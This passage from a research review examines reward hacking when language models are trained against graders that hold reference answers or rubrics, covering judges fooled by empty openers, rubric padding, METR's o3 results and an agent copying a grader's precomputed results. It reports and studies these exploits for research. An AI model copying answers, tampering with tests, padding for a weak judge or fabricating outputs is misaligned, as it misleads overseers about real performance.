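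The form of the information also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), Kara and Ersoy compared a teacher given the full reference solution with one given a critique of the policy's own attempt. To write the critique, a critic model copied the policy's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones, in the policy's own style. Its instructions described the reference as "an answer key, not a required path". According to Robert and Qader, the critique led to a score 5.27 points higher than the full solution did and 16.11 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. The full solution changed the teacher's preferences even at steps the policy had already got right, while the critique concentrated the changes on the errors. The critique method also runs a critic on every attempt, so the two methods differ in more than what the teacher reads.

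Two correct solutions can train the policy differently. In *One Teacher, Many Views*, Saadi and Wang (2026) kept the problem and the policy's attempt fixed and swapped one valid solution for another. The teacher's probabilities could change substantially, so the policy was learning from the solution's wording and order as well as its mathematics. Averaging the teacher's probabilities over several partial views of the solution made them less sensitive to the swap on 80.4 per cent of 500 problems.

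Short hints can work as well as a complete solution. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced solutions averaging 657 tokens with three kinds of hint, 18 to 39 tokens long, that named a method, described how to approach the problem or gave only its category. The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model the full solution was best, perhaps because a small model needs more detail. The final answer alone came within 0.2 points of the full solution for the two larger models. These are small differences between peak scores, but two of the three kinds of hint also did better than the full solution in repeated runs with the two larger models.

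These comparisons between references don't show how much the policy would have improved without a reference. Shrestha and Tessier (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* by removing the solution or replacing it with the solution to a different problem. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks without extended thinking.

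| Teacher used in training | What the teacher read | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 35.6 |
| Answers directly | Correct solution | 59.5 |
| Answers directly | Solution to another problem | 67.6 |
| Thinks first | Correct solution | 59.4 |
| Thinks first | No solution | 60.3 |

The two kinds of teacher had different training settings, so only teachers of the same kind can be compared fairly. The correct solution did not help with either kind. A solution to another problem contains nothing that could solve this one, so the policy probably learned a more careful way of working that the model already had in its thinking mode. The correct solution sometimes did help with smaller models and with other training data.

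Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using 5,319 problems and six versions of each reference, from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points from a teacher without a reference, 1.7 from one that read a wrong answer and 3.1 from one that read a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over no reference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With SmolLM3-3B, the complete trace added 2 points midway through training, but by the end the model scored lower than it had before training, whichever version was used.

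These findings make it less likely that the gains come from memorised answers, since a teacher with no answer produces most of them. They also mean that a higher score is weak evidence that the policy learned anything from the solution. The average can also rise while performance on some problems falls. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt success rate from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent. The policy became more reliable on problems it could already solve but lost some of its rarer successes.

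### Measuring the leak

References may help more when they contain something the model does not already know. Penaloza and colleagues used a stronger model's actions, without its reasoning, as hints during training, then tested the policy on new tasks without hints. On customer-service tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 23.9 per cent of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning and 27.3 per cent after a form of self-distillation that kept the task reward. A second method, which trained the same weights both with and without the hints, reached 31.1 per cent. On travel planning, the three figures were 27.5, 37.5 and up to 44.1 per cent. The policy therefore learned something it could use on other tasks, although self-distillation made a smaller model worse at search tasks outside its training.

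The researchers also searched the policy's messages for words such as "hint", "secret" and "privileged", to check whether it revealed that it had received help. When the policy could read the extra information, it was instructed never to mention it, but the share of attempts containing these words rose during training with all three kinds of hint. One travel-planning attempt included the reminder "Avoid mentioning hints". Deducting 0.1 from the reward for each occurrence reduced the share only modestly and did not noticeably change task performance.

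When the researchers tested Qwen3-8B without the extra information, these words did not become more common over 300 training steps. The habit of mentioning hints seems to have depended on having hints in the prompt. But a keyword search can detect only a policy that mentions its help. A policy could memorise answers or learn to skip necessary checks without ever writing "hint". The results on new tasks are better evidence that the policy gained some skill, because answers memorised from the training tasks would have helped little there.

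## Does the policy's access predict exploits better than the grader's?

In most of the experiments so far, the grader had the reference and the researchers changed what the policy could read. Comparing the two kinds of access also requires evidence on how much a reference improves the grader's verdicts and which exploits still work when the grader uses the reference well.

### Judges that hold the right answer

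A judge model with a reference answer has an easier task than the policy, because it only has to compare two answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, a response and the reference answer, and asked whether the response was correct. The judges did well on ordinary responses. GPT-4o's agreement with human markers was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a public set of such comparisons, GPT-4o was right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a program that matches mathematical expressions. All of these judges had the reference, so the figures don't show how much of their accuracy came from it.

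The same judges also accepted empty responses. The researchers discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking as correct. The researchers then tested ten empty responses, including a blank space and a lone colon, on five sets of questions.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average (%) | Worst case (%) |
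|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained to reject openers | 0.1 | 2.9 |

These judges are old, but the result shows that a judge can have a reference and still not use it properly. Qwen2.5-72B always had the right answer, yet it accepted empty responses to primary-school mathematics problems 87.6 per cent of the time. That fell to zero when the researchers removed the question from its instructions and left the answer in. On open-ended reasoning questions, the same change reduced acceptance only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent. The judge in the last row was retrained on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong, and it still agreed with people as often as GPT-4o did.

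Only the judge received the reference answers, so the policy in the collapsed run had nothing to copy. It found the openers because they earned rewards.

Giving a grader more of the reference can even make it worse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, the policy receives only the question and an image, and the model that extracts its answer for grading normally never receives the target answer. In a test on 1,000 deliberately bad responses, revealing the target to the extracting model raised the share wrongly given credit from 11.5 to 15.7 per cent for responses with no final answer, and from 18.0 to 22.4 per cent for responses written to fool the grader. False credit probably rose because the extracting model sometimes copied the target instead of finding the policy's answer. Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed (95.0 per cent with the target hidden, 94.6 per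 cent with it shown).

### Better judges, same rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the rubric fixed and changed the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with the weak judge GPT-4o-mini and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The policy received only the question. Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to accept, and asked a panel of three stronger models to check them:

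exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reject / weight of all new credits

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent on medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent on science, with no upward trend. The strong judge made about a seventh as many wrong awards, but they were of the same kinds. For example, both judges gave full credit when a response met half of a two-part criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

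Even correct verdicts did not guarantee better answers. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they read the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding.

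The study also contains an indirect measure of what a policy would do if it could read the rubric. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions, collected its responses, and calculated how likely the policy was to write each one with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(response | question) − log p(response | question, rubric)]

The average is per token, and a gap near zero means the policy already writes as if it had read the rubric. In all four runs, the gap closed as the panel's scores rose, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, although the reward kept rising. From then on, the policy was learning the judge's mistakes, which are not written in any rubric and so would not have been revealed by reading one.

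Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw a similar split when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. The training judge's score on a separate benchmark rose to 72 per cent, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined. To counter this, they dropped a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single criterion was always rewarded. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's late scores from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The paper describes the rubric as an input to the judge, never to the policy.

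*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), whose policies also answered without seeing the rubric, traces much of the damage to scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results. Before training, the researchers edited a model's medical answers and rescored them. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A policy trained on this reward learned to write answers four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. On physician-written criteria, which were not used in training, the model's score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the judge instead gave one mark for the whole list, with the same wording for the criteria, the score ended at 36.7.

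The paper also comes closest to testing the effect of the policy's access to a rubric. One of its comparison methods, RuscaRL, uses the rubric to guide the policy's attempts during training but keeps the same summed reward. It scored 31.9 on the rubric benchmark, the same as ordinary training, and its score on the physician criteria fell just as far. This is only a hint that the guidance had no effect on padding, because RuscaRL also differs from ordinary training in other ways.

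Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that some exploits need no reference, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a secret bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response had some irrelevant feature, such as a favoured word or self-praise. They never told the policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, about the bonus, but it learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare in the policy's ordinary responses for training to reinforce it. After training on health questions with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 after the same training without a bonus.

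These changes to the grader affected how much the policy padded, flattered or wrote empty phrases. Changes to the policy's access affected whether it could cheat. Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* ended nearly all successful cheating, and sealing SWE-bench Pro stopped GLM-5.2 from opening local answer files. In the study that trained models on leaked answers, even a faultless grader would have rewarded copied answers.

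### METR's comparison of two task suites

The best-known evidence that the policy's access is the better predictor of exploits comes from METR's June 2025 tests of o3. On HCAST, METR's general task suite, o3 hacked the reward in 0.7 per cent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where o3 could see the whole scoring function, it did so more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent.

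METR suggested that seeing the scoring function might explain the difference, but so might two other factors. The RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and the two suites used different scaffolding, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. The comparison also doesn't separate access to references from access to the grader's code. A scoring function contains the code as well as any references, so o3 could learn how the grader checked an answer along with what it expected. The rates also combine all kinds of reward hacking, so an increase in test tampering would raise the RE-Bench figure as much as an equal increase in copying.

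Later work indicates how much task difficulty could contribute to the exploit rate. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on data-processing and programming tasks, each with a standard and a harder version. The harder version had the same shortcuts but took about twice as much work to complete honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model had a higher exploit rate on the harder version, with o3's rising from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent.

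Difficulty therefore matters, but an increase of two thirds is much smaller than a factor of 43. Access had a moderate effect in the same benchmark. Restricting only which files the agents could open cut the average exploit rate by 37 per cent. In one case, o3 was supposed to search a large log for certain records, but it found a file of the grader's precomputed results and copied them in two steps. When the folder containing that file was removed, the same agent did the search. METR's two suites may have differed more than Thaman's conditions did, and the effects of several differences may have multiplied. The factor of 43 is evidence that the environment matters, but it can't be attributed to the visible reference.

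### Which access does each exploit need?

A single rate for "reward hacking" hides the pattern that the hypothesis predicts, because each exploit depends on something different.

| Exploit | What the policy needs | Does hiding the reference stop it? | Does a grader with a better reference stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The answer, or enough to work it out | Yes, unless the answer leaks | No, because a copied answer is correct |
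| Special-casing | Test inputs and their expected results | Mostly | Only if the reference adds new inputs |
| Padding, flattery, empty phrases | A judge that rewards them | No | Sometimes, if the judge also uses it well |
| Rigged comparisons, early exits | Knowledge of how the grader works, or a good guess | No | No |
| Test tampering | Write access to files the grader uses | No | No |

The policy's access to the reference predicts exploits better than the grader's in the first two rows, but in the third, the grader's quality is the better predictor. In the last two, neither the policy's access nor the grader's is enough to predict the exploit. Hiding an answer key prevents copying, but the policy can still pad its answers if the judge is weak.

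Hiding the criteria might even encourage some exploits. In Thaman's benchmark, agents completed chains of up to seven linked steps. Exploits became sharply more common at the fifth step, the first one graded against criteria that the agents could not check. Thaman suggests that agents are more likely to take shortcuts when they can't verify their own work. The most common exploit was to skip an earlier step or fabricate its output, which agents can do without seeing a reference. But adding a fifth step also makes the chain longer, so the hidden criteria may not be the cause.

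### Is the claim true by definition?

A sceptic could object that the hypothesis is nearly trivial, because a policy can't copy a reference that it can neither read nor reconstruct. The policy's access would then predict copying only because copying requires access.

The objection is right that no experiment is needed to show that copying stops when the reference is really hidden. But we can't infer from the definition how often a model will copy from a reference it can read, and models with identical access differ widely. In Thaman's standard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used one in 13.9 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning, used one in 0.6 per cent. These rates cover all exploits, not just copying, but they show that a model's later training can matter as much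 as its opportunities.

Which tasks lead a policy to copy is also an empirical question. The simplified model of copying and solving predicts copying on hard tasks, yet Claude Opus 4.8 apparently retrieved many fixes that it could have written itself. The definition also leaves open whether the habit of copying persists once the reference is gone, and this question has the least evidence so far.

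A second objection is that the policy's access may look like the better predictor partly because researchers have varied it more. In training with answer keys or tests, the grader almost always has the reference, and a factor that hardly varies can't predict much, however important it is.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies both kinds of access independently on the same tasks. That would require training four copies of one model on the same programming problems. Two copies could read the tests and a sample solution, and two could not. Within each pair, the same judge would have the tests and solution when grading one copy but not the other. The policy would never have write access or see the grader's code, which avoids the ambiguity in METR's comparison. Each condition would need several runs, because the point at which a policy first finds an exploit can depend on chance.

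To hold difficulty fixed, the researchers would first measure how often the untrained model solves each problem without help, and then compare the four conditions separately on easy and hard problems. The copies without access should receive the same kind of file from a different problem. Otherwise, the copies would differ in prompt length as well as in the information they receive.

The reward could not be used to count exploits, since a successful exploit earns a high one. Each type needs its own check:

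- For copying, replace the reference with a wrong one after training and see whether the policy follows it.
- For special-casing, run the programs on new inputs of the same difficulty.
- For padding and flattery, compare the training judge's verdicts with those of a stronger panel.
- For tampering, which should be impossible here, record any attempt to edit the grader's files.

Gabor and colleagues checked their detection methods against human review and against each other. The same precaution makes sense here, so people would also have to read a random sample of the programs, including ones that no method had flagged.

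Let c(p, g) be the rate of copying, where p is 1 if the policy can read the reference and g is 1 if the grader has it. The average effect of each kind of access is then

policy's effect = ½[c(1,1) − c(0,1)] + ½[c(1,0) − c(0,0)]

grader's effect = ½[c(1,1) − c(1,0)] + ½[c(0,1) − c(0,0)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copying rate is 40 per cent when both the policy and the grader have the reference, 10 per cent when only the policy has it, and zero in the other two conditions. On average, the policy's access would raise copying by 25 points and the grader's by 15, so the hypothesis would pass. But the grader's access would also quadruple copying among policies that could read the reference. That could happen if a grader with the reference accepts every copy, while a grader without it rejects many for lack of explanation. The two averages would hide this, so all four rates should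 be reported.

The hypothesis would gain support if copying and special-casing rose much more with the policy's access than with the grader's, on both easy and hard problems, while padding and flattery did not. It would lose support if policies seldom used a reference they could read, or if the grader's access changed copying just as much. Policies without access might also use more padding and empty phrases instead, leaving the total amount of reward hacking unchanged. The claim about copying would still be supported, but hiding references would have changed the kind of cheating without reducing it.

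The same four copies could then be tested on new problems with a flawed grader and no readable reference, as proposed earlier, to see whether the habit carries over.

<!-- Note to the editor: I did not use S5 (METR's post). The tool refused the metr.org copy as "not to be used" and ruled out other addresses, which seems to cover the post itself. The METR passage relies only on your brief and on earlier sections, and has no S5 marker. Please confirm whether it, and the earlier sections' use of the post, can stay. -->
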